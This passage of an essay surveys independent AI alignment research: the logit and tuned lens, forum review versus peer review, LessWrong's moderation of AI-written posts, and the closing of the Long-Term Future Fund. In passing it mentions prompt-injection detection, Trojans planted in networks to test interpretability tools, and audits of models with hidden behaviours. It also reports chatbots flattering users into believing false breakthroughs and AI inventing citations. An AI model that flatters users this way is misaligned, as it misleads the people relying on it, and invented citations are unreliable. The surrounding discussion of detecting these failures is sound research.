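Each layer has its own A and **b**. In the three-number example, suppose the remaining layers add −2, 4 and −2 to every state, whatever the text. The logit lens leaves out these additions and gives "oreceptor" 81%, although the model would not predict it. With **b** set to −2, 4 and −2, the middle state becomes 2, 5 and −1, and the tuned lens gives "oregressive" 72%. Layers may also represent the same information in different ways, and the matrix A corrects for this. If two of the numbers swapped roles halfway through the model, A could swap them back.

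The researchers trained A and **b** to bring the lens's output as close as possible to the model's final output. Training creates a new risk, because the lens may learn to find patterns that the model never uses. To test for this, they found the directions in the internal state that mattered most to the lens, replaced each with its average value, and measured how much the model's output changed. In layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model.

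The tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens on every model family tested, and with much less bias. Its practical uses were less impressive. It detected prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to make a model misbehave, almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. But an existing method that uses a single layer did just as well on those five, better on two of the others, and worse on only one.

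nostalgebraist's post was therefore right about GPT-2 and unreliable as a general method, and it took more than two years for somebody to publish a thorough correction. But the correction was possible because nostalgebraist had released working code and reported the failure on GPT-Neo. Belrose and colleagues thank nostalgebraist for discussions that led to their paper.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

The original version is still in use, largely because it needs no training. Bau Lab, a university research group, teaches it in a chapter on reading models' internal states and credits an "anonymous blog post" with the first attempt on a model like GPT. COAI Research's *The Logit Lens*, a beginners' tutorial, runs it on Llama-3.2-1B and warns that predictions may settle at a different layer than in GPT-2.

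LessWrong users were still linking to the post in July 2026. Posts that linked to it in the past year or so cover extracting secret knowledge from models, auditing models with hidden behaviours, and whether anyone can interpret reasoning that a model does not write out. A link doesn't prove that its writer relied on the method, and some of the writers are working on possible successors to it. One post from December 2025, for example, presents "activation oracles", language models trained to explain another model's internal states.

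Researchers today can use the logit lens for a quick first look at a model. Sensible results are a reason to investigate further, but the lens itself may be responsible for nonsensical ones.

### Where theory and experiments appear

The logit lens was unusually easy to test because anyone with a copy of GPT-2 could run it, whereas many forum posts contain nothing to run. In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected the field's forum posts and papers and used software to sort them into topics. They found that the field was growing fast, with several subfields developing in parallel. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly in papers, and the quality was uneven. They also thought that young researchers had trouble finding their way into the field because researchers shared ideas quickly and in many places.

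The study describes where people publish, so it can't show that either place makes research better or worse. But the division matters for quality because theory, which is harder to check than experiments, mostly appears without formal review.

| Kind of claim | Example | How a stranger can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | The logit lens gives readable guesses on GPT-2 | Run it |
| General | It does so on other language models | Run it on more models |
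| Mathematical | Two agents must share a natural latent | Check the proof |
| Forecast | Far more computing power would probably be enough to build transformative AI | Check the calculations, then wait |
| Conceptual | A definition captures what people mean by "abstraction" | Argue about it |

A post can contain several of these. Wentworth's theorems, for example, can be correct even if his definition of abstraction doesn't help anyone align an AI. A funder considering an unknown writer can hire a mathematician to check the theorems, but has to rely on judgment for the rest.

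### A trial of peer review in 2021

Adam Shimi, whom the Long-Term Future Fund later paid for a year of research, tried to find out whether reviewers could do better than ordinary commenters. In February 2021, *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* announced that he, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret would review the forum's posts in depth. They hoped to learn enough to write guidelines for an official review process. Their own project was unofficial, though LessWrong's staff supported it.

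adamShimi (2021), in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, asked readers which posts to choose. Wentworth answered that most discussion on the forum should tolerate unfinished ideas, but that an author who is confident of a result should be able to invite people to "come at me bro". He offered five of his own posts, including one on abstraction, and said that objections to their usefulness would count as well as errors in the proofs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, suggested starting with the posts that had the most karma, because flaws in popular posts matter most.

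The first review covered a post by Kokotajlo himself, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. Kokotajlo had asked whether researchers could build transformative AI with the ideas of 2020 if they had a trillion times more computing power than was available that year. The reviewers objected that his argument mattered only if that much computing power could become available soon.

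In the comments on *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, Kokotajlo replied that he had not assumed this and didn't believe it. An earlier forecast had put the chance that 12 orders of magnitude more compute would be enough at 50%, and he thought it was more like 80%. If the whole forecast rises in proportion, the chance for smaller increases rises too, so a 20% chance that six orders of magnitude would be enough becomes 32%. One of the reviewers admitted misreading a sentence in the post, but still saw no reason why scenarios that need a trillion times more compute should be evidence about what a million times more could do.

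Another participant then made the objection precise with a game. A player tosses two fair coins and scores 1 if the first is heads. If the first is tails, the player scores 2 if the second is heads and 3 if it is tails. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 therefore have chances of 50%, 25% and 25%. An observer who sees that the second coin is heads can rule out a 3. Scores of 1 and 2 then have a 50% chance each, because the second coin doesn't affect the first. Raising their original chances in proportion would wrongly give 67% and 33%. Ruling out the slow scenarios for AI might likewise raise the chance of medium ones and leave the chance of fast ones almost unchanged. Kokotajlo agreed that this made a fair amount of sense, though he doubted that it described AI.

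So the review contained a serious misreading, and the public debate afterwards was more useful. Someone involved in LessWrong's annual review of old posts later agreed that the reviewers had characterised Kokotajlo's argument unfairly. In a journal, he might have had to satisfy those reviewers before anyone else could read his work.

The second review covered a purely conceptual post, Demski's research agenda on how an AI could learn human norms when no source of feedback is fully reliable. Perret objected to the main example, language, because there is no single correct way to use it. Perret also thought that a technical section belonged in a separate post, and that Demski had not argued there that the goals were critical for safety. These comments are useful, but they concern the examples, the presentation and the case for the work. Perret could not test whether an AI would learn norms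 in the proposed way, and ended by saying that the reviewers were "quite hopeful".

The trial also raised the question of consent. One commenter pointed out that academic reviews are usually private, and feared that public ones would discourage people from posting rough ideas. They wanted reviewers to ask for permission, while one reviewer thought it was enough to notify authors beforehand. A newcomer hoping for a grant has more to lose from a harsh public review than Kokotajlo did, so asking first seems reasonable.

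### Karma as a measure of quality

Without formal reviews, readers often have only karma to go by. In one LessWrong discussion, a user joked that a post proposing to look for a target gets 50 points, an allegory about targets gets 500, and a post reporting a direct hit gets 40 and a "thanks". The complaint was that people who make specific claims face much stricter standards than people who suggest a new way to frame a problem.

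Others thought this was exaggerated. One pointed out that most posts about framing also fail and are forgotten. Another blamed audience size, since far more people can follow a general essay about AI risk than a technical result on training methods. A third writes literature reviews that usually score between 40 and 70 and regularly gets offers of work because of them. Some also argued that a preparadigmatic field needs new frames more than it needs details.

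The audience explanation fits the low scores of both Byrnes's long post on social drives and the first sparse autoencoder replication. Low karma on a technical post may therefore mean only that few people understood it.

Reputation also distorts the scores. The EA Forum ranks posts by votes too, and Emrik argued there, in *Emrik's Shortform*, that established authors attract votes partly because they are established, which makes it harder for good newcomers to be noticed. Emrik suggested letting authors post anonymously for the first week, but was not sure this would be better overall, since a known name also helps readers choose what to read.

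Kokotajlo's suggestion to the reviewers is a better use of karma. A high score shows that many people have read a post and liked it, which is a good reason to check the post carefully rather than skip the check.

### Forum review and peer review

In a LessWrong debate about how to review alignment research, one participant listed why people in the field avoid journals: a four-month wait for a decision is considered good, few reviewers know the subject, many put in little effort, and alignment researchers often haven't learned to write the kind of paper that machine-learning conferences accept.

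Peer review is also inconsistent. For *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues had two independent committees judge the same submissions to a leading machine-learning conference. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and the organisers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if they ran the process again. Researchers have rarely studied whether peer review improves papers. Most of the experiments have been in biomedicine, and PLOS Blogs' *5 Things We Learned About Journal Peer Review in 2021* (2021) describes a systematic review in that field that found only three more trials than a similar search five years earlier.

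Forums are faster than journals and have room for results that journals might not want, including negative results that can save other people months of work. nostalgebraist could report that the lens failed on GPT-Neo without having to explain why. In the Alignment Forum's collection of reviews, one author looks back on a paper whose main contribution was negative results about interpretability. The paper led the author's team to abandon the subject a few months later.

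But criticism on a forum usually comes after publication, and only if somebody chooses to write it. In 2025 a critic went through the model behind the timelines in *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast that Kokotajlo co-wrote. One of the modellers accepted some of the criticisms and promised changes. By then many people had read the forecast, and a commenter argued that journal review would have provided this scrutiny before publication. A good reviewer would have provided it, but the NeurIPS results suggest that nobody can count on getting one. A self-taught writer with no reputation can't count on attracting a determined critic either, as Möhn found.

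One of LessWrong's organisers proposed a compromise in *Review AI Alignment posts*. The site already ran an annual review, in which users reassess and vote on older posts, and the organiser asked alignment researchers to use it for the 88 nominated alignment posts from 2021. The organiser had been reluctant to create anything more official because the field had no agreed standards to apply.

Rohin Shah, who had judged Rahtz's essay good enough for an interview, often found alignment posts confused or lacking in argument, but he doubted that reviews would help. He wrote that reviewers would have to reason better than the authors to fix the posts. He wanted someone to go through the details, but expected reviewers to repeat familiar disagreements about whether the work was worth doing. One reader replied that reviewers didn't need to make fewer mistakes than the author, only different ones.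 Shah conceded the point but still did not expect reviewers to catch much.

Shah was already reviewing work privately, and estimated that making those reviews public would take perhaps ten times as much effort, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds. If the best criticism happens in private documents, it mostly reaches authors who already know people like him, and few outsiders receive it.

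Others in the same debate wanted bigger changes. One thought LessWrong was probably worse than academic publishing as a system for safety research, and proposed ranking research posts by structured reviews and citations instead of ordinary votes. The participant who had listed the problems with journals proposed a new journal that would pay its reviewers, reject unsuitable papers within about a week and send first reviews within two weeks. Someone answered that several people had suggested a journal or conference before, but none had been started.

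Paying reviewers seems the most promising of these ideas, since too few experts have time to go through details. It would help most with experiments and proofs. Paid experts might still disagree about conceptual work for the same reasons they do now. Shah guessed he had spent about six months of his life on such disagreements.

### Casper's criticism of isolation

Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, argued in a series of forum posts called *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* that people who study interpretability for AI safety had cut themselves off from the rest of interpretability research. He said they read one another, gave new names to known problems and repeated existing work. He discussed the series with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2023).

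Casper's examples included superposition, the overlapping of concepts that sparse autoencoders try to undo. Other machine-learning researchers had long studied a closely related problem, which they called "disentanglement", and he thought the separate vocabulary had confused a generation of newcomers. He also thought that safety researchers relied too much on toy problems, used methods that were unlikely to work on larger systems, and produced tools that engineers hardly used. He proposed testing tools on practical tasks. In one project, he and his colleagues planted "Trojans" (hidden faults set off by a particular trigger) in neural networks and measured whether interpretability tools helped people find them.

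A commenter defended some of the renaming, arguing that a new description of an old problem can lead to new ideas. Casper agreed that this happens, but did not think it justified redundant work done in isolation.

The logit lens supports both views. nostalgebraist unknowingly repeated a published technique, and a better search might have found it. But people adopted the forum version, with its plots and notebook, for GPT models, and Belrose and colleagues credit nostalgebraist with introducing it. Repeating the work did little harm in this case, but it does more when someone spends a year of grant money on a question that another field has already answered.

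The separation has since narrowed, at least among established researchers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews what remains unsolved. Its lead author, Sharkey, wrote the forum report that Cunningham and Riggs replicated. Casper is a co-author, alongside researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT. The final version appeared in September 2025 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal.

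Self-taught newcomers are still more exposed to the problem than people with a supervisor. A supervisor can quickly point out that an idea has another name and a large literature. Without that help, newcomers have to search for papers using terms they have not yet learned.

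## How LessWrong screens new writers now that AI can write posts

LessWrong's moderators must approve a newcomer's post before anyone can correct it. They tell new users that a first post is rather like a job application. Since 2023 they have raised the standard for approval, at first because so many people were arriving and later because AI was writing so much of what they submitted.

### The rules since 2023

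About four months after the release of ChatGPT, the moderator Raemon announced in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023) that standards would probably rise. The worry then was about human newcomers, many of whom wanted to discuss AI but had little interest in the site's standards of argument. In the comments, a moderator suggested limiting everyone to one comment a day and one post a week until they earned some upvotes. The moderators also hoped to publish a list of what they rejected, so that others could check whether the rejections were fair. In the meantime, they would heavily downvote weak posts. One newcomer wrote that they would much prefer a clear rejection to "a death by a thousand cuts".

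Two years later, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) set the first rules on text written by large language models (LLMs). Writers could use AI as a writing assistant if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. They were supposed to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. A later note barred first-time writers from using any AI-written text.

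The moderators eventually admitted that the rule about style had amounted to a ban, which they enforced "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users". In early 2026 they replaced it with the rules in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, which still applied at the end of the year. Text that AI wrote or substantially rewrote must go in a labelled block that names the model. Code needs no label, and neither does research done with AI if the author writes it up in their own words. Software rejects a post if the text outside the blocks scores too high on an AI detector, even if the author is well established. Moderators are unlikely to approve a newcomer's first post if it consists mostly of these blocks.

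The moderators' main reason is that a post is a kind of testimony. Readers assume the author believes each sentence and could explain why. An author who let AI write a sentence may discover, when asked about it, that they don't believe it.

Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, objected to the new rules. Nanda often dictates a draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose in Nanda's style, and then edits the result. The rules, read literally, would have required labels on several of Nanda's most popular posts. The moderators answered that those posts were fine and that the detector had scored them zero. They also offered to let authors ask for permission to skip the blocks, but one moderator did not trust people, especially the "daily deluge of new users", to judge whether they stood behind AI-edited text.

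Another user thought this implied one rule for Nanda and another for everyone else, but that it made sense because Nanda had a record of good work. It does make sense, though newcomers are still trying to start such a record.

### How many posts the moderators reject, and why

In 2025 Raemon estimated in *Raemon's Shortform* that the moderators had about 30 new users to process each morning, and sometimes 60. Raemon thought they rejected more than half of these users, and probably more than three-quarters, for poor AI-written work. For comparison, a user counted 507 posts published on the site in February 2026.

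*I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty* (Ruby, 2026) gives firmer figures. Ruby, another moderator, used Pangram, the detector LessWrong relies on, to check samples of 80 posts by new users and 80 by established users from each year.

| Year | New users' posts flagged | Established users' posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 16% | 3% |
| 2026 | 74% | 6% |

With only 80 posts in each group, the 74% figure could easily be off by ten percentage points, but the rise since 2024 is far larger.

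Some newcomers insisted that they had not used AI, so Ruby also checked for false alarms. Pangram flagged none of 1,226 passages written on LessWrong before 2020, although Ruby had picked them as likely to fool it. The true false-alarm rate for such text is therefore probably below 0.25%. The rate may be higher for people writing today, who may have picked up phrases from chatbots or let a grammar tool rewrite a sentence. One user complained in 2025 that moderators had rejected a post as AI-written when no AI had been involved. The test also didn't measure how much AI-written text Pangram misses.

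LessWrong's moderators list their rejections publicly in the site's *Moderation Log*. In a sample of ten posts from mid-2025, they had rejected seven for relying on AI, two as "difficult to evaluate", and one because they could not tell whether a person had written it. One of the seven writers had said that ChatGPT only helped with editing and summarising and that all the arguments were their own. Moderators also reject posts for covering only the basics of AI.

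In its guide for new users, LessWrong reassures them that a first submission, or even several, may fall short, and promises to tell them what to change. But in its standard rejection notice, it says that the site gets many AI essays every day and that the moderators don't have time to review them all thoroughly. A newcomer with a promising but badly explained idea may therefore get a form letter, while Byrnes, who started posting in 2019, got objections from people who had read his bad ideas.

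The queue may also discourage people who write without AI. In *What's Wrong With LessWrong?*, Isha Yiras Hashem (2026) described posting an essay on another forum first because people there would not hide it for looking unimpressive. LessWrong's moderators then approved the essay, and Hashem added a note thanking them and admitting that their approval somewhat undermined the argument.

### Breakthroughs that chatbots encouraged

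Many of the rejected newcomers believed they had discovered something. In 2025 Raemon wrote that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent, recursive process" they had found while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's table showed an average closer to eight a day, up from less than one in the past. Another user spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish such a discovery, and all of them suggested LessWrong.

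eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, wrote a guide for people in this position. Typically, a chatbot has confirmed the breakthrough during a long conversation, the idea combines several fields and invents new terms, and the person has never published in the area. The guide recommends these checks:

1. Give a document about the idea to a different chatbot, with its memory of past conversations turned off, and ask for a critical analysis without revealing who wrote it. Chatbots tend to praise work that the user presents as their own.
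2. State a hypothesis that an experiment could prove wrong, publish the prediction in advance, and run the experiment.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, link to the evidence, and politely ask people for comments.

The first check takes a few minutes, but the second can take weeks, and eggsyntax admits that people often spend years learning to do it well. The commenter Charlie Steiner thought the second check set an unrealistic standard, because plenty of good science involves no new experiment. Steiner would instead ask whether the person knows the current state of the field and has worked hard to make the idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax mostly agreed, but feared that people who had fooled themselves would seize on any exception.

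Steiner's test is better for conceptual alignment research, which often has no experiment to run. But it is harder for outsiders to apply alone, since they can't easily tell how much of the field they are missing.

Warnings don't always work. One user read the guide while developing a theory with AI's help, half-decided it didn't apply, and carried on "with a spectre of dread". The experts the user contacted never replied, probably because they were receiving so many similar messages.

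By early 2026 the moderators saw fewer of these discoveries and more reports of machine-learning experiments, which were harder to judge. Raemon described a typical author as someone with a degree in another subject who admits to being no expert but has made a reasonable effort to check the work. The experiments sounded plausible, but the posts usually didn't explain why they should be interesting. The moderators disagreed about whether a couple of the experiments were genuine.

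Byrnes would have fitted that description in 2019. The moderators used to need only a page or two to tell someone like him from a person with nothing to say, but now they have to understand the experiment.

### Other places with the same problem

The blogger Scott Alexander has noticed the same problem among applicants to ACX Grants, his program supporting projects in science, policy and charity. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 grants from 654 applications (6.4%). Alexander told the rejected applicants that many had great ideas, and that some missed out because the evaluators could not study their proposals in enough depth or because there wasn't enough money. He added that "a few of you were suffering from LLM psychosis", meaning delusions that chatbots had encouraged, and urged them to get help.

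A few out of 612 applications is a much smaller share than LessWrong's moderators see, possibly because chatbots send fewer people to ACX Grants. But Alexander was counting people who seemed unwell. He did not say how many applications AI had written, or how many good ones the evaluators had lacked the time to recognise.

In October 2026 the preprint server arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 that September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". arXiv called the limit a stopgap. Submissions still rose in October, to 42,152.

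A limit like this restrains people who submit a lot and hardly affects an outsider with one good paper. It would not help LessWrong much, because the site's problem is thousands of people who each submit one post.

The EA Forum automatically labels posts according to their Pangram score. It used to ask authors to disclose their use of AI, but careful authors disclosed too much and careless ones too little. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader wrote that they wanted to give new users a chance but found that most of their long posts were entirely AI-generated, and that even reading the titles had become tiring. This hurts genuine newcomers, because readers stop opening posts by names they don't know.

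### Why a polished post is weaker evidence

Suppose 1,000 newcomers each submit a post, and 20 of them can do good alignment research. (The numbers here are invented.) Without AI, half of those 20 write a strong post, and so do 1% of the other 980. That makes 10 strong posts by people who can do good research and about 10 by people who can't, so a funder who reads a strong post has roughly an even chance of having found a good researcher.

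If AI lets 20% of the others write a strong post, they produce 196. Able people then write only 10 of the 206 strong posts, about 5%, even though they are no worse at writing than before. If AI also helped all 20 able people write strong posts, their share would still be only about 9%.

The general rule is:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(strong post | able) / P(strong post | not able)

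The odds that a newcomer is able start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Without AI, 50% of able newcomers and 1% of the others produce a strong post, so a strong post multiplies the odds by 50 and brings them to about even. With AI, the share of the others who produce one rises to 20%, so a strong post multiplies the odds by only 2.5, to about 1 to 20.

A funder or moderator can add a second test. The table shows the effect of a detector that catches 90% of AI-written posts and never flags a human-written one, and the effect of a live conversation that 80% of able people and 5% of others pass.

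| Situation | Strong posts by able people | Strong posts by others | Share by able people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| AI, no second test | 10 | 196 | 5% |
| AI, then a detector | 10 | 28 | 26% |
| AI, then a conversation | 8 | 10 | 45% |

The detector helps a good deal, but only because the example assumes that the able people wrote their posts themselves. If they had used AI too, the detector would remove nine of the 10, and their share would fall to about 3%. The conversation step nearly restores the old odds, but it requires 206 conversations. Before AI, talking to everyone with a strong post would have taken a funder about 20.

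LessWrong relies on a detector that measures AI use rather than quality. One commenter on *Raemon's Shortform* argued that the site needs a measure of quality for posts that few people have voted on. The commenter added that readers want to see AI-assisted work from a junior researcher at the MATS training programme, but not from an outsider. To strengthen the argument, the commenter posted an AI-written version of it. Other users found it emptier than the original. After rereading it, the commenter agreed and conceded that heavy use of AI is an acceptable sign of low quality for now.

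### What AI does for outsiders

The example treats any strong post as a nuisance if its writer is not able. It leaves out that AI can also help people do better research. Someone with no programming experience can have an AI agent write and run an experiment. Someone with no colleagues can ask an AI for objections to a draft at any hour, whereas Soares had to send his questions to strangers on a mathematics help site.

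LessWrong's rules allow all of this. Its moderators don't object to AI doing the research behind a post, and one was sure that AI had done much of the work for a recent study by an established alignment researcher. eggsyntax likewise said people were wrong to mock any use of AI in science. Another user described using ChatGPT to generate strange ideas and Claude to criticise them. The resulting post reached 35 karma, more than any of Möhn's research posts.

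AI may also help newcomers find earlier work whose vocabulary they don't know. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports that De Vaan and colleagues found that papers written with AI's help cited a wider variety of sources, including more books, but could not tell whether the citations were appropriate. AI also makes up some citations. An audit of 2.5 million papers estimated that those from 2025 contained about 147,000 invented references. The problem was especially common among small teams and early-career authors, who have fewer people to catch such mistakes.

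Deciding whether to use AI is harder for people writing in a second language, because it can translate their work well but the result may read like the posts that moderators reject. According to one widely shared piece of advice on LessWrong, broken English now puts readers off less than a chatbot's style does.

One critic of the rules argued that producing good alignment research with AI is hard enough, and that people who do it shouldn't also have to persuade others to read it despite the label. A moderator replied that AI could not yet produce such research cheaply enough to do without a human expert, who could check the result and either write it up or vouch for it. Models have improved since that exchange in early 2026, so the claim about AI's abilities is weaker now. The need for an expert is still a difficulty for outsiders, who have no reputation of their own and may not know an expert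 who would vouch for their work.

### Evidence that is harder to fake

Working code still helps, especially if it has already found something. Markus Englund won $50,000 from ACX Grants for software that detects fabricated data. He had already built the tool and run it on 92 published papers. It found irregularities in five, which led to two corrections and probably a retraction. An outsider can do this without knowing anybody, though it may take weeks and some money for computing, and somebody still has to check the results. Since AI agents can write code, most of the evidence of a person's ability now comes from the choice of problem and the result.

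A computer-checked proof requires even less trust in its author. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program verifies every step, so readers can rely on an unknown author's proof as much as a professor's. AI can also write these proofs, so someone who never learned the language can produce one. But the program checks only that the conclusion follows from the definitions. Someone still has to judge whether a definition, such as Wentworth's definition of "abstraction", captures the intended concept. A proof found by AI is still evidence for the theorem, but it is hardly any evidence of the poster's ability.

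An outsider needs only an hour and some courage for a live discussion, but it is a greater burden on the other person. Such discussions therefore tend to go to people who already have an introduction, as happened when the Long-Term Future Fund's Alex Zhu recommended researchers he knew from conversation. They also favour fluent English speakers and people in convenient time zones. A funder could reduce the advantage of connections by choosing some interviewees at random from all applicants who pass a basic check.

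Trial work is the best evidence of the five kinds discussed here, because a supervisor sees over weeks how someone deals with setbacks. The outsider needs pay or savings for that time. Supervised places are now so competitive that people need other evidence to get one, and a reference helps.

A newcomer can build a long record of comments without an introduction or money, as Byrnes did, but it takes months or years. Comments are harder to fake than a post because other people choose the questions, and a writer who relies on a chatbot has to keep its answers consistent across threads. Comments are also dated, so nobody can quickly produce a record that spans two years.

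This kind of evidence favours people who started early. Byrnes and Wentworth certainly wrote whatever they posted in 2019 themselves, but someone who joins in 2026 can't prove that about any comment. One user proposed measuring effort by recording how long writers spend editing a draft in LessWrong's editor and how many changes they make. But the editor LessWrong introduced with its 2026 rules also lets AI agents edit drafts, so an agent could produce the same record.

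Another suggestion was to set a much higher standard for the main site and give students a separate channel for weaker work. The commenter who proposed this said that LessWrong used to accept weaker posts from students because they learned from the responses, but that AI-written posts would soon be at least as good as the students' and nobody would learn from the replies to them. Moderators would still have to work out which submissions came from students.

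## The closing of the Long-Term Future Fund in 2026

Independent researchers need funding, however good the evidence of their ability. Turner, Wentworth, Shimi, Riggs and Leake all received grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. Between 2017 and 2026 the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, the group it belonged to. The average grant was about $42,000, enough to pay one person for about five months at the rate the fund used in its own estimates.

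More than a third of that money went out in 16 months. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, who managed the fund, reported paying out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. They accepted 37.4% of applications, or 50.0% excluding those they rejected without a full evaluation. Even 37.4% is almost six times the share that ACX Grants accepted in 2025.

### The shortage of 2023

FTX collapsed in November 2022, about two-thirds of the way through that period, and the whole field had less money. The fund's managers raised their standard for grants at the end of the year. By their own scores, the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022. Applications also rose, from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023.

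By July 3, 2023 the fund had $992,871 left, about as much as it had spent each month that spring. Until they could raise more, the managers put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met the higher standard. If the applicants of 2023 were about as good as those of early 2022, then of every 100 who would have received a grant before, 72 met the higher standard and only about 43 would have received their money immediately. The 37.4% acceptance rate therefore probably overstates the chances of anyone who applied that summer.

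Not every applicant knew about the hold. One applied at the end of April and heard nothing over the next four months, despite emailing twice. A manager apologised when the applicant brought it up in public. A prompt rejection would have been kinder, because the applicant could have looked for other work.

Other funders were also short of money. Lightspeed Grants, a smaller programme, received about 600 requests that year, totalling around $150 million. One evaluator found $15 to $20 million of projects that met the usual standard, but expected the programme to give out only $5 to $10 million.

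### What a million dollars bought

In late 2024 one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers argued that it needed well over $1 million a year. At about $100,000 per person per year, a million dollars would pay for ten years of one person's work. The manager imagined half the money supporting five to ten people who were training or changing careers, and the other half supporting two to five full-time independent researchers. The manager called this a minimum that was arguably too small.

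The low end of that range assumes quite high pay, but the fund sometimes paid that much. In 2023 it approved $220,000 for a year of Turner's research, and at that rate half a million dollars would support only about two people. Habryka, who evaluated the grant, thought self-employed people should generally receive 20 to 40% more than employees, since they pay for their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. After FTX collapsed, he wondered whether the fund should cut its stipends substantially and accept losing some talented people.

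By 2024 the fund's manager also expected to make fewer grants to people at the start of their careers, and more to successful mid-career people and those who already had some training. More than two-thirds of the participants in a typical MATS group applied to the fund, and many of their applications were competitive. A self-taught forum writer who applied in 2024 was therefore competing with people who had just spent months with a mentor.

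The fund knew little about whether its grants to beginners had worked. When a reader asked in 2023 how many recipients of upskilling grants were doing useful work several years later, a manager answered that nothing was public yet. The managers' quick checks suggested that the grants were often useful, and they hoped to publish something more thorough. Without those results, donors could not tell whether moving away from beginners was sensible or had kept another researcher like Wentworth out of the field.

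### Why the managers closed the fund

Caleb Parikh, who led the fund at the end, explained the decision in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). The managers had other work that they thought was more valuable. Habryka, for example, had just started a funding platform called Lightcone Commons. The fund had always relied on people who spent most of their time on research or running organisations, because Parikh thought full-time grantmakers struggle to develop deep knowledge of any one area. But making many small grants takes somebody's full attention.

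Parikh also pointed out that the fund had few competitors in 2017, whereas several funders now make many grants for technical safety research, policy and career changes. In 2024 the manager who defended the fund had doubted that this would happen soon, having seen several proposed replacements fail early. Serious talk of closing the fund had begun by January 2022.

The last reason is the most relevant to independent researchers. The fund was legally part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and many of the grants that most excited Parikh also created the most legal risk for the charity, including grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to politics. A charity that pays another charity can rely to some extent on the recipient's legal status, but when it pays a person it has to establish that the work is charitable. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and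 Parikh began to avoid considering some of them. Parikh called this a preference and added that the charity was trying to make such grants easier.

The managers closed the fund instead of handing it to new people because they thought its reputation depended on their own judgment. About $3.7 million remained. They set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and gave $0.9 million to a successor at EA Funds.

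Because Habryka was both a manager of the old fund and the founder of the platform, Lightcone waived its fees on the transfer. One reader welcomed this but was more concerned that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. Readers had made the same complaint about the fund's 2019 grants, and changing platforms does not resolve it.

A shortage of money in the field did not cause the fund to close. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide were directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety, and expected the total to pass $1 billion soon. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, published by 80,000 Hours, warns that with so few grantmakers, much of the new money could take years to spend. 80,000 Hours' main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also the largest funder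 in the field. Parikh disagreed that evaluators' time was the main limit, and cared more about whether anyone would notice important ideas that others had overlooked.

If Hazell and 80,000 Hours are right, small grants to individuals are likely to decline first, because a grantmaker can move far more money by spending a week on one $5 million grant than on a few $50,000 ones.

### The Transformative AI Fund and Lightcone Commons

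EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which began with about $1 million and aims to raise much more. Its full-time head, Lowe Lundin, previously ran an AI grantmaking programme at another foundation. Parikh, who advises the new fund, wanted to preserve a place where individuals could apply at any time "without needing an introduction".

| | Long-Term Future Fund | Transformative AI Fund | Lightcone Commons |
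|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Just under $35 million over nine years | About $1 million to start | $15–25 million planned for the first round |
| Size of grant | About $42,000 on average | Usually below $150,000 | No set size |
| Who decides | Part-time managers | A full-time team | Each donor, usually on an evaluator's advice |
| Applications | Always open | Always open | Always open, with a round about every three months |
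| Individuals | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |

Individuals can apply to the Transformative AI Fund, but its main aim is to help people start organisations. EA Funds argues that a great deal of philanthropic money from AI is about to arrive, and that the field lacks organisations to hire people and spend it. By one estimate it cites, the new wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. Whether a project gets tried often depends on a first grant of $25,000, and many large funders don't make grants that small.

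EA Funds says the field already has plenty of upskilling grants, courses and fellowships, so someone who wants to study alone for six months has a weaker case than the open application form suggests. An independent researcher with a specific new project has a better case, particularly if the project might grow into an organisation.

Lightcone Commons is much larger. Habryka's announcement, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), provisionally listed $10 million from Jaan Tallinn, if others gave as much, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving. Smaller donors brought the total to roughly $24 million. The platform charges donors 5% on top of each grant, of which it keeps 3% and gives 2% to the evaluators whose advice the donors follow.

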